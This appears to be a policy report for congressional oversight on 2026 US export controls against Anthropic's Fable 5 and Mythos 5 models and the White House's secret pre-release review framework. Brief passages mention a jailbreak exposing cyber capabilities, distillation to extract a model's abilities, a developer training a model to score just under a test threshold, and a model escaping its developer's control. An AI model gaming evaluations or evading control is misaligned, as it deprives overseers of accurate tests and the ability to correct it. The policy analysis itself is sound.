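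If the engineer worked for Anthropic and could open the files, Commerce's case would be much stronger. Anthropic might still respond that the deemed-export rule covers human-readable source code "but not object code", the machine-readable form of a program. Weights resemble object code in that computers run them and people cannot usefully read them. But the Harvard essay argues that access to weights probably is a release of technology, and this seems the more natural reading if somebody could build a working copy from the files.

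The status of Commerce's own rule on weights is unclear. The Biden administration added weights to the control list in January 2025. According to Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay, the Trump administration rescinded that rule, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. The regulations still included a provision on AI model weights as of 17 August 2026.

#### The answer

The engineer received the answer, so the dispute is over whether it contained anything the law controls. Export law defines technology, roughly, as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein argues that this could cover some of a model's outputs, such as information that helps an adversary build or use tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for the engineer, it would be natural to say that Anthropic had released source code or technology to her. A list of flaws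 in her own program falls somewhere between attack code and clearly uncontrolled information, such as a recipe.

This is probably the best argument for the order, and part of the reason Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible". It has two weaknesses. Export law would normally require Commerce to say which controlled items the information helps someone make or use, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter named none. The argument also justifies controlling only dangerous answers, but Lutnick required a licence for the models as a whole. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend the wider ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

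Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, defends this kind of precaution from an export lawyer's standpoint. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners access to cyber capabilities, the conservative course was to stop the deemed export first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a reasonable emergency policy, but as a legal argument it assumes there was a deemed export to stop. BIS also said in a 2016 rule, which the Harvard essay cites, that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. That undermines the argument, because an answer that nobody has yet asked for looks like potential access at most.

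#### Access alone

The remaining possibility is that letting the engineer use the model was itself an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an expansion of laws on technology transfers to cover "mere usage".

For years, BIS had told companies nearly the opposite. In a 2009 opinion, it found that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, providers did not have to monitor activity on their servers, though they remained responsible for what they actually knew. In 2011, BIS added that a foreign employee who maintains a provider's servers does not, by doing so, receive a deemed export of the customers' files. In the most relevant opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) responded to a company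 that had asked about online stores whose customers use a program "in the cloud, without downloading the product". As DeButts (2014) explains, BIS confirmed that letting people use export-controlled software this way does not export it to them. Mayer Brown reports that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June and that companies widely rely on them.

The government can fairly reply that these opinions were never very satisfying. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed of the 2014 opinion that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as if he had installed it at home. The point has more force for a model like Mythos 5, because an attacker wants the software flaws the model finds and has little need for a copy if he can query it all day. A rule that controls only copies may miss most of the danger. But this is mainly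 a reason to change the rule. Companies had arranged their businesses around the old one, and Commerce gave them no notice that it had changed its position.

Commerce could also argue that access gradually hands over the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories have extracted capabilities from its models this way. The Harvard essay counters with object code, which the rules exclude from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of extraction alone should not make access to a model count as a release.

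The comparison works reasonably well for the engineer in Ohio, who asked one question. It works less well for an organisation that sends millions of queries to copy the model, because extraction is then the purpose and not just a possibility. Commerce could probably defend a control aimed at that conduct more easily than a ban on all foreign users. Anthropic's warnings would support such a control, and a committee could ask whether Commerce considered it.

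A government lawyer might also cite the EAR's restriction on transferring passwords and similar "access information" when the person transferring it knows that this will release controlled technology or software. An Anthropic account comes with a password, but it lets the user send questions to the model without giving access to the weights. Whether the restriction applies therefore still depends on what counts as a release.

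#### Software that anyone can get

The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to published software, meaning software "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The regulations list subscriptions open to anyone as one way to publish. According to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion because Fable 5 was on general sale.

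The exception for published material fits Fable 5 and Mythos 5 awkwardly. Anthropic sold access to Fable 5, but customers could not copy the model or pass it on. Mythos 5 went only to selected partners, so nobody could call it published. The exception better suits open-weight models, which anyone can download. Commerce would then have more power over models that developers can withdraw than over models that nobody can recall, which would be an odd result for security policy.

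Anthropic could still use the exception as a fallback. If Commerce insisted that access to Fable 5 amounts to receiving the software, Anthropic could answer that it had then given the software to the whole public. Commerce would have trouble arguing that access counts as a transfer under the restriction but not under the exception.

Under the published rules, giving the engineer an answer was probably not an export unless the answer contained controlled information. The result would be much the same if she moved home to Toronto. The answer would then cross the border, so Commerce would no longer need the deemed-export rule, and the exclusion for object code would no longer apply. But the weights would still be in Virginia, and BIS's opinions on cloud software would still weigh against treating her use of them as an export.

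### What the House bill suggests about existing law

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The Senate had not passed it when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Rozenshtein says the House thought the bill was needed because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of software over the internet. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a legislative judgment that BIS needed more authority, which Lutnick appears to have assumed it already had.

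This is useful evidence, but I would not expect a court to give it great weight, and members should not either. Only one chamber passed the bill, more than seven years after a different Congress wrote ECRA. Legislators also sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency already has. And the House may have relied on BIS's interpretation. If BIS had written in its own opinions that cloud access was not an export, members would naturally think a bill was needed, even if BIS had misread the statute.

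The bill raises a more awkward question about the administration's candour. Any advice that Commerce gave the House about the bill before January would show what the department then thought its powers were. If officials told members that they could not regulate remote access, and then regulated it five months later, they should explain what changed.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only reported lawsuit against the June order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington, after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA. According to the Harvard essay, Legion also argued that Fable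 5 and its outputs were protected informational materials.

Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek a preliminary order blocking its enforcement, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he sued because of the precedent. "Who's to say they can't do this any other time against another company," he asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Anthropic did not join the case. Its spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter quickly.

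Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion had then dropped its claims. The case ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful, so Rothrock's question remains open.

### How little the courts can review

Even if the controls had lasted, Legion would have faced a serious obstacle in challenging them. People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 law that requires notice and comment for many rules and lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. With two narrow exceptions, Section 4821 of the US Code exempts the export control functions that officials exercise under this part of ECRA from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review.

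Congress did this deliberately. The export control law of 1979 already exempted Commerce's actions from judicial review under the APA, and was the only major export statute to do so, according to the National Academies Press. There are respectable reasons for the exemption. Officials may have to act within hours, their evidence may be secret, and judges are poorly placed to decide how dangerous a shipment is.

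A company can still sue by arguing that officials violated the Constitution, or that they acted so far outside the statute that they had no authority at all. The second argument, known as an ultra vires claim, is very hard to win because an agency's misreading of the law is not enough for a court to step in. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected such a claim by Federal Express against the Commerce Department. Legion might have argued that the order was not an ECRA function, and so fell outside the exemption, because access is not an export. It is unclear whether a judge would have accepted this.

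Anthropic's one other option was to trust its lawyers, keep serving foreign users and defend itself if the government prosecuted. Few companies would risk the penalties in Lutnick's letter over a disputed definition.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much difference ordinary judicial review can make. When Anthropic challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk, the government had to give the court its administrative record, the file of documents behind the decision. The judge could then compare the government's reasons with them. "The record is slim", she wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At a hearing in July, she had said the record had "gotten worse for the government" over time, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal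 and baseless'* (2026). Anthropic was less successful in a separate case about a different rule. A divided panel of the appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models, and the company has asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Nobody outside the executive branch has done this for the June order, and courts have little occasion to under ECRA. Before amending the EAR, the president must notify two congressional committees and explain why, but a letter to one company is not an amendment. The administration therefore needed no public comment and no advance notice to Congress, and it withdrew the order before a judge could rule. I think this lack of outside review is the strongest legal argument for oversight hearings, since Congress took most of these decisions away from the courts. At a hearing, Congress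 can make officials state their legal theory in public, though it cannot strike down an order there.

### When a request becomes coercion

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 is harder to examine legally. The exemption in § 4821 would not protect officials who used no ECRA power, but courts generally review orders and other final decisions, and there may be none to review when a company agrees to a request.

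Officials may ask a company to do something, try to persuade it, criticise it, or warn it about a danger it has missed. The clearest legal limit comes from free speech cases. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop the gun-rights group, partly by offering to be lenient about unrelated violations. The Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's words, in context, as a threat of adverse government action. Courts look at the tone of the message, whether the official has power over the company, whether the official mentioned consequences, and how the company understood the message.

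This test gives a mixed result for OpenAI on the public evidence. The Anthropic order was two weeks old, so officials did not need to mention export controls for OpenAI to think of them. But the request came from the White House, not BIS, and nobody has published its wording. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling the limited release a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability". A company might write this because it feared what would follow a refusal, or because it expected the government's testers to reassure its customers.

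Michael's threat in October to use export controls on companies that do not cooperate can't show what anyone intended in June. It would matter much more in a dispute over a later request, because after a senior official has said this publicly, his colleagues will find it difficult to make a request that carries no threat.

The free-speech cases may not apply, because courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech under the First Amendment. The California judge told government lawyers that their position seemed "at odds to me with the First Amendment", but that case concerned formal orders against Anthropic, not a request about a launch. If release is not speech, OpenAI would have to argue instead that officials used a threat to obtain something that no statute allowed them to demand. The success of that argument would depend partly on whether the Anthropic order was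 legal. A warning that Commerce will use a power it has is ordinary hard bargaining, but the warning is more troubling if Commerce lacks the power and the company complies because challenging it is too risky.

It is also unclear who would sue. OpenAI wants good relations with the government, and by July it had launched broadly. A customer who had to wait would need to show that officials caused the delay and that OpenAI would not have staged the launch anyway. The Supreme Court rejected a similar case in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because social media users could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own judgment, caused the platforms to remove their posts. The best evidence would be messages between officials and the company, which a customer is unlikely to have before suing.

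### Legal questions for witnesses under oath

An official's testimony can establish how the executive branch interprets the law, though it does not settle whether that interpretation is correct. Outsiders have had to guess the interpretation from a short letter. Lutnick and Kessler are the obvious witnesses on the order to Anthropic.

- What exactly was the export: the weights, particular answers, or any use of the models? Would the engineer in Ohio have needed a licence to ask for a soup recipe?
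- When did the interagency process under § 4817 identify models like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as emerging technology, and when could the public comment?
- Which military-intelligence users and uses did BIS have in mind, and why did the letter cover citizens of Canada and Britain?
- Does BIS still stand by its cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014? If it does, how was the order consistent with them? If not, other companies that sell software over the internet need to know.
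- Did Commerce consider a published control that would apply to every developer? Mayer Brown points to a temporary category in the EAR, known as 0Y521, which could have told all companies which capabilities concerned the government.
- Is the provision on model weights that remained in the regulations in August in force?
- When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, did Commerce also give up the legal theory behind them, or does it believe that it could send the same letter tomorrow?

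The White House staff who approached OpenAI should face different questions. A committee could ask which legal authority, if any, they believed they had, and whether they told the company it could refuse. It could also ask whether anyone mentioned export controls, government contracts or Anthropic. If the witnesses say OpenAI was free to decline, members should ask what the administration would have done on 26 June if the company had declined.

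## What would hearings need to examine in the government's standing review of new models?

In June, officials handled models case by case. Since August they have had a standing procedure, which presumably applies to every later launch by a participating company. Few people outside the government and the largest AI companies have read it. A committee that studied only what happened in June would not learn the current rules.

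### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

The public part of the procedure is section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which fills about a page of the Federal Register. It gave agencies 60 days to prepare classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

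The order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", not before its public release. The public launch comes later, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners-only stage can last. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in that stage before its reported clearance.

The order also has no step for what happens after the tests. Officials do not approve or reject models, and section 3 ends with a clause saying it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The June controls on Anthropic probably did not contradict the text of this clause, though the Center for American Progress calls them a stark contradiction of it. The clause limits only how officials may interpret section 3, while section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and Commerce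 relied on export control law for the Anthropic letter. A developer could therefore decline the review without breaking any rule in the order, and Commerce could send it an export control letter the same day, which is why critics speak of de facto licensing.

Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A company therefore cannot sue under the order if it thinks the NSA has misjudged its model or if officials have left it off a partner list.

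The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, wrote in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) that a voluntary review may also miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the testers have too little time. The criteria are narrow in that the tests cover only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model count as covered.

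### The August framework

The administration says it finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, an article by the Croatian outlet tportal based on Axios reporting. An official said many more companies were now involved. But the White House would share its criteria for covered models and its testing methods only with developers and researchers who needed them.

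The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News checked, and on 6 October, when two Democratic senators complained about it. No leak of the full text or formal replacement has come to light since, though anonymous sources have described parts of it. The most serious attempt to obtain it has been a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy. On 7 August the group asked four agencies for the complete text under the Freedom of Information Act (Protect Democracy, *Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). In a declaration filed with its motion of 1 September, Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that neither the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor the Treasury had acknowledged the request.

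The White House science office then produced 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the pages showed little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Those names are modestly useful to a committee drawing up a witness list.

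### The case for secrecy

According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, the White House argues that tests related to national security could contain classified information. This argument is strong for the tests themselves. Suppose the NSA measures whether a model can break into a particular kind of industrial control system. Publishing the test and its threshold would show attackers which systems the agency worries about, and perhaps which ones it has no test for. A developer could also train a model to score just under the threshold without making it any safer.

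Officials may also need to act within hours when someone finds a dangerous flaw in a model that is already on sale, and a public notice could tell attackers about the flaw before anyone has fixed it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, promised that the administration would act "with urgency should there ever be a real issue" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

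These reasons justify keeping some things secret, but not most of what the framework reportedly contains. An attacker would gain little from knowing how a company submits a model, who decides, or how long each stage lasts. An official implied that some of the framework is unclassified when he told Axios that the government does not publish everything that is unclassified. Urgency may justify acting before giving reasons, but not withholding them months later.

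The White House could publish its review procedure and keep the tests classified, much as the Federal Reserve did with its bank stress tests. For years the Fed published the scenarios and results but kept much of its modelling confidential, partly so that banks could not tailor their holdings to it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has pointed to the way financial regulators worked out risk models with the industry, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. If officials think publishing even the procedure would be dangerous, a committee could ask them to go through the framework page by page in a closed session and explain why.

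### The exemption for open models

The most important reported detail of the framework is that it would exempt open-source and open-weight models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three unnamed people familiar with the policy. The order contains no such exemption, since it defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone.

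The exemption has a sensible rationale. Open models had not matched the best American ones when the White House finished the framework, and Chinese companies, which make many open models, were unlikely to submit them to the NSA. If only American developers of open models went through the review, it could slow them down but not their Chinese competitors.

The exemption would matter only for open models dangerous enough to cross the threshold, because the NSA would not count the others as covered. But officials would want to see such a model before any other, because nobody can recall it after its release. An open model may cross the threshold fairly soon, given how close Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came to the leading American models in July.

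The effect of the exemption depends on its wording. Exempting models that people can already download would be harmless, since it is too late to review those before release. But if the exemption also covers an American company that plans to publish the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, officials may give up their only chance to examine that model in time. A committee could ask Kratsios which exemption the framework contains, and whether the NSA agreed to it.

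### Who runs the review

At least six bodies have some part in reviewing models or dealing with their developers.

| Body | Documented role | What a hearing could clarify |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency | Its director determines which models are covered. | Whether it also recommends delays or restrictions |
| Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | They designed the framework with the NSA. | Who gave final approval to the text |
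| White House cyber and science offices | They advised on the threshold and the framework. | Whether they can overrule the NSA |
| CAISSI, the Commerce testing centre | It tests models and their safeguards. | Who sees its findings first, and who can change them |
| Gold Eagle | It works with companies to find and fix software flaws. | Whether it also decides who gets early access |
| Super Intelligence Force | It coordinates federal work on AI and is studying the risks. | Whether it has any say over a release |

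Gold Eagle may have more power than its stated purpose suggests. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a claim by CNBC's anonymous sources that the government now uses Gold Eagle to approve the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme, though the White House calls participation voluntary. Gold Eagle's legal basis is also uncertain. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the government says Gold Eagle needs certain statutory protections, which were due to lapse as early as 30 September unless Congress extended them. A committee should ask which protections Gold Eagle relies on now.

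The Super Intelligence Force is the newest of these bodies. Clayton chairs it and reports to President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other members Trump named are Michael, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Its charter calls for addressing AI threats without overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

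At its first meeting, the force asked the president's council of science advisers to study the risks. *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, lists the study's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". David Sacks, who publicly defended the June controls on Anthropic, co-chairs the council, so members of Congress may want to know whether he will work on the last subject. The force's 120 days end around 12 February 2027, a few weeks after the new Congress meets.

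Nothing public shows that the force approves or blocks individual releases. But Michael, a vice chair, manages the government's relations with AI companies, including how they report incidents. An executive who receives a request from him may not care much whether it comes from the force, the Pentagon or the framework.

#### The independence of the testing centre

The testing centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 but kept it as the industry's main point of contact in the government, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and lost much of its standing. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated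 Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November. One director lasted only days in April and the next a few months. The head of its parent institute is now its acting director.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office that the article does not name. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House has neither confirmed nor denied the account. It did not answer specific questions about the centre and gave only a general statement about the Super Intelligence Force and the study of risks. Some critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money.

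Hearings would need to examine whether White House staff can change a technical finding or stop it from reaching the people who need it. If the centre's researchers did praise Fable 5's original safeguards, as Anthropic claims, a committee could ask whether anyone has since pressed them to revise that finding. Contact with the White House is not alarming in itself, because the centre has always belonged to a department whose head the president appoints, and under the order, White House offices and Commerce both help run the review.

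### What the White House Accord adds

The Accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September deals with the companies' own conduct. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that each company should have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The Accord is broader than the order because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as cyber ones. But it is not binding, and no agency is responsible for supervising it. Clayton says the force has agreed on how to ensure that companies carry it out. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

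The libertarian Cato Institute likes this approach but notes in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the companies' duties are clear, while nobody has said when, how or on what grounds the government may intervene. The Center for American Progress has a similar complaint about the review, though the two think tanks agree on little else. Cato also mentions that the FTC might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise, which would make the Accord less voluntary than it looks.

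The audits could also help a committee check the government's own testing. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, which Biden's similar 2023 pledge did not include. If the NSA considers a model too dangerous to release and the embedded experts disagree, members could call both to testify.

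### Lines of inquiry

#### The threshold for restricting a model

The order's threshold determines only which models are covered. No published rule specifies what result would lead officials to request or impose a delay, so a developer cannot know in advance what it has to fix.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that sets a very demanding standard for blocking a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which relays a Politico report, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or severely injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. On the public evidence, the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have qualified, so Anthropic has an obvious interest in this standard. Officials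 could reasonably object that waiting for an imminent danger means acting too late. Members could still use the draft to ask Lutnick: "Would your June order have met this standard? If not, what standard did you use?"

Hearings should also examine whether testers evaluate a model with its safeguards on or off. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so testers could hardly tell them apart with the safeguards off.

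#### Equal treatment of comparable models

A capability test restrains officials only if models with similar results receive similar treatment. The public can't check this, but members should be able to do so fairly easily in a closed session, using the NSA's classified scores. They could ask the agency for a single table showing each tested model's score, how long its review took, and what officials asked of the developer. Different treatment may have a good explanation, such as stronger safeguards at one company. Officials should be able to explain each difference without referring to their relationship with the company's executives.

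#### Notice and appeal

Michael says the government put Anthropic under export controls within two hours of the company's refusal to pull back its model. A company that believes officials have made a technical mistake can hardly prove it in that time, and the order gives the company no way to appeal afterwards.

Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could halt one on its own. The Center for American Progress accepts that presidents may need a clear power to restrict models temporarily, but wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Requiring a judge's approval first could delay action by hours in an emergency. A law could instead let officials suspend a model immediately for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend the suspension. A member could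 ask the NSA's director, "If a company thinks your testers are wrong, who hears its case, and how soon?"

#### Trade secrets

A company that joins the review gives officials early access to one of its most valuable products, and the Congressional Research Service expects officials to also ask about the model's design and training data. The order promises to protect confidential information and intellectual property, but the Research Service warns that collecting such details in federal systems may attract attackers. Someone with a stake in a competitor could also profit from knowing what a model can do before it launches.

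Another problem is that the FTC chairman sits on the Super Intelligence Force. If the FTC can use what companies hand over for testing to build a case against them, they will hand over as little as possible. A committee could ask who outside the testing teams has seen unreleased models or their results, what financial interests those people have, and whether the FTC may use the material.

#### Record-keeping

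Many of the disputes about June concern phone calls that each side remembers differently. Informal reporting from the testing centre to the White House could cause more such disputes. A written record could help prevent them, and it would also protect officials, who could show that they acted on a test result and not on a grudge. Members would need to ask the centre's acting director whether the centre keeps the original of each finding its staff send to the White House, along with a record of every change anyone requests.

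#### The use of Chinese models

Restrictions on American models could lead customers to switch to Chinese ones, which anyone can download and which the framework reportedly exempts. A short delay probably has little effect, since most businesses can wait a few weeks for a better model. Unpredictable withdrawals may matter more, because a company that has built its product on a model needs to know that the model will still be available next month.

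The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should get help with access to covered models. If they are left off the partner lists, they may defend their networks with freely available models, some of which will be Chinese. Members could ask a few of them, along with the cloud companies that host open models, whether their use of Chinese models changed in June and changed back in July. A temporary rise would suggest that the restrictions caused it, while a steady rise all year would point to price or quality.

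### Trusted partners and the favouritism concern

Under the order, developers and officials "collaborate" to choose trusted partners, but it doesn't specify who makes the final decision. Partners are supposed to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which could describe almost any large organisation. A hospital chain or software company left off the list has no right to an explanation.

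The Center for American Progress warns that the administration could secretly designate the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner and give it the latest models before an election. The Center also suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. It finds it "easy to imagine" officials secretly demanding changes to a model's outputs as a condition of its release.

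No public evidence shows that any of this has happened, and the Center does not claim that it has. Nobody has reported that either party's committee received or was refused early access to a model, and no developer has said that officials made a release depend on political content. Because the partner lists and the framework are secret, the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be in an open system, but it is no reason to assume misuse.

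The first hypothetical is also more plausible than it sounds. Russian hackers broke into the Democratic committee's computers before the 2016 election, so either party could credibly argue that it needs the best defensive tools. An official who wanted to help one party could accept its application on those grounds and let the other's wait. The benefit would probably be small if the early access lasted 12 days, as it did with GPT-5.6, and the party left waiting could still use other models. But nothing in the order would prevent or reveal such favoritism.

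The administration has shown that it cares what models say about politics, which gives hearings a reason to ask whether the review considers political content but doesn't prove that the review does so. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, citing Wired, reports that staff at the testing centre received instructions in 2025 to prioritise reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated. Trump has also signed an order against "woke AI", but that order concerns the models federal agencies buy, and the government may specify what it wants as a customer. Making political content a condition of public release would be far more serious, and probably unconstitutional.

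The administration's critics can also point to its treatment of Anthropic. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* accuses the administration of pitting companies against one another and of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on how their technology may be used. But officials also restricted GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had no comparable dispute with them. That fits a concern about dangerous capabilities better than a plan to reward friendly companies.

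The partner lists would be the best evidence on favouritism. Disclosing them while a model is restricted would let thieves know whom to target, but most of that risk disappears once the model is on general sale. For each model that has since launched publicly, a committee could ask who proposed each partner, who struck names off, and whether any political organisation applied. On content, members could ask every official who dealt with a developer whether they discussed a model's political answers while its release was pending. Officials could answer in open session, since a yes or no would reveal nothing about the cyber tests.

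## What has Congress asked so far, and what did it learn?

Members of Congress have put many of these questions to the administration, mostly by letter. They sent the first letter within a week of the order to Anthropic. A month later, one senior official answered a few of the questions at a hearing about his agency's budget. No known hearing between June and early December 2026 was called to examine a release decision, although committees held several on related subjects.

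### The House letter of 18 June

Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, all members of the House, wrote to Lutnick six days after he restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. All four knew the subject fairly well. Liccardo represents much of Silicon Valley, Obernolte had just proposed a package of AI regulations, Lieu leads a Democratic commission on AI, and Franklin joined a bipartisan House task force on AI in 2024, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

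Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, contains twelve questions. The members asked which laws Commerce relied on and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in § 4817. They requested the facts behind the claimed military-intelligence risk, the technical evaluations, and the names of the bodies that did them. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard.

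Other questions covered when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic, whether they asked for a voluntary pause, and how long the company had before the order arrived. The last question was whether any other developer had received a similar letter or would receive one. Outsiders have almost no way to answer that, because "is informed" letters are not public. Anthropic announced its letter within hours, but a company with a less visible product could comply without disclosing its letter.

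The members asked for a response by 26 June and said they would welcome a briefing or, if necessary, a classified roundtable for their colleagues. Commerce did not immediately respond to Duncan's request for comment, and it is unclear whether Lutnick ever answered the members. He eased the controls on the day of their deadline and withdrew them four days later. This made the four questions about how and when Anthropic could restore access moot, but the other eight remain relevant.

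### Kessler's testimony on 14 July

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, was the only witness listed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's (2026) notice for its 14 July hearing on the agency's budget. In his prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and for 669 enforcement positions, up from 299. He also discussed tariffs and a rule that keeps software from foreign adversaries out of American cars. The statement did not mention Anthropic or the release of AI models, so members who wanted to raise the June order had no written position to question him about.

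Several of them raised it anyway. Press accounts cover only some of the exchanges, so Kessler may have said more than the following.

#### The evidence behind the order

Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House before Lutnick sent his letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the report, according to S&P Global. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, the testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

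This is the most specific thing an official has said on the record about the evidence for the order, and a committee could check it. If the centre evaluated Fable 5 before the letter went out on 12 June, it should have a dated document. But in the reported exchange, Kessler said whose job it is to assess models, not what the centre had found or when. Anthropic says the centre's researchers later agreed that Fable 5's original safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the earlier evaluation covered the underlying model rather than its safeguards, or if the researchers changed their minds. Jayapal could have cleared up much of this by asking when the evaluation took place.

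#### Interagency review

The claim that the order needed no interagency review is S&P Global's paraphrase of Kessler, whose quoted words are more guarded. He said that when BIS issues such letters, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review.

The four House members had instead asked about the process for identifying emerging technologies under § 4817. Kessler's reported answer does not resolve their question, though readers of the headline claim might think it does.

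#### Standards and threats

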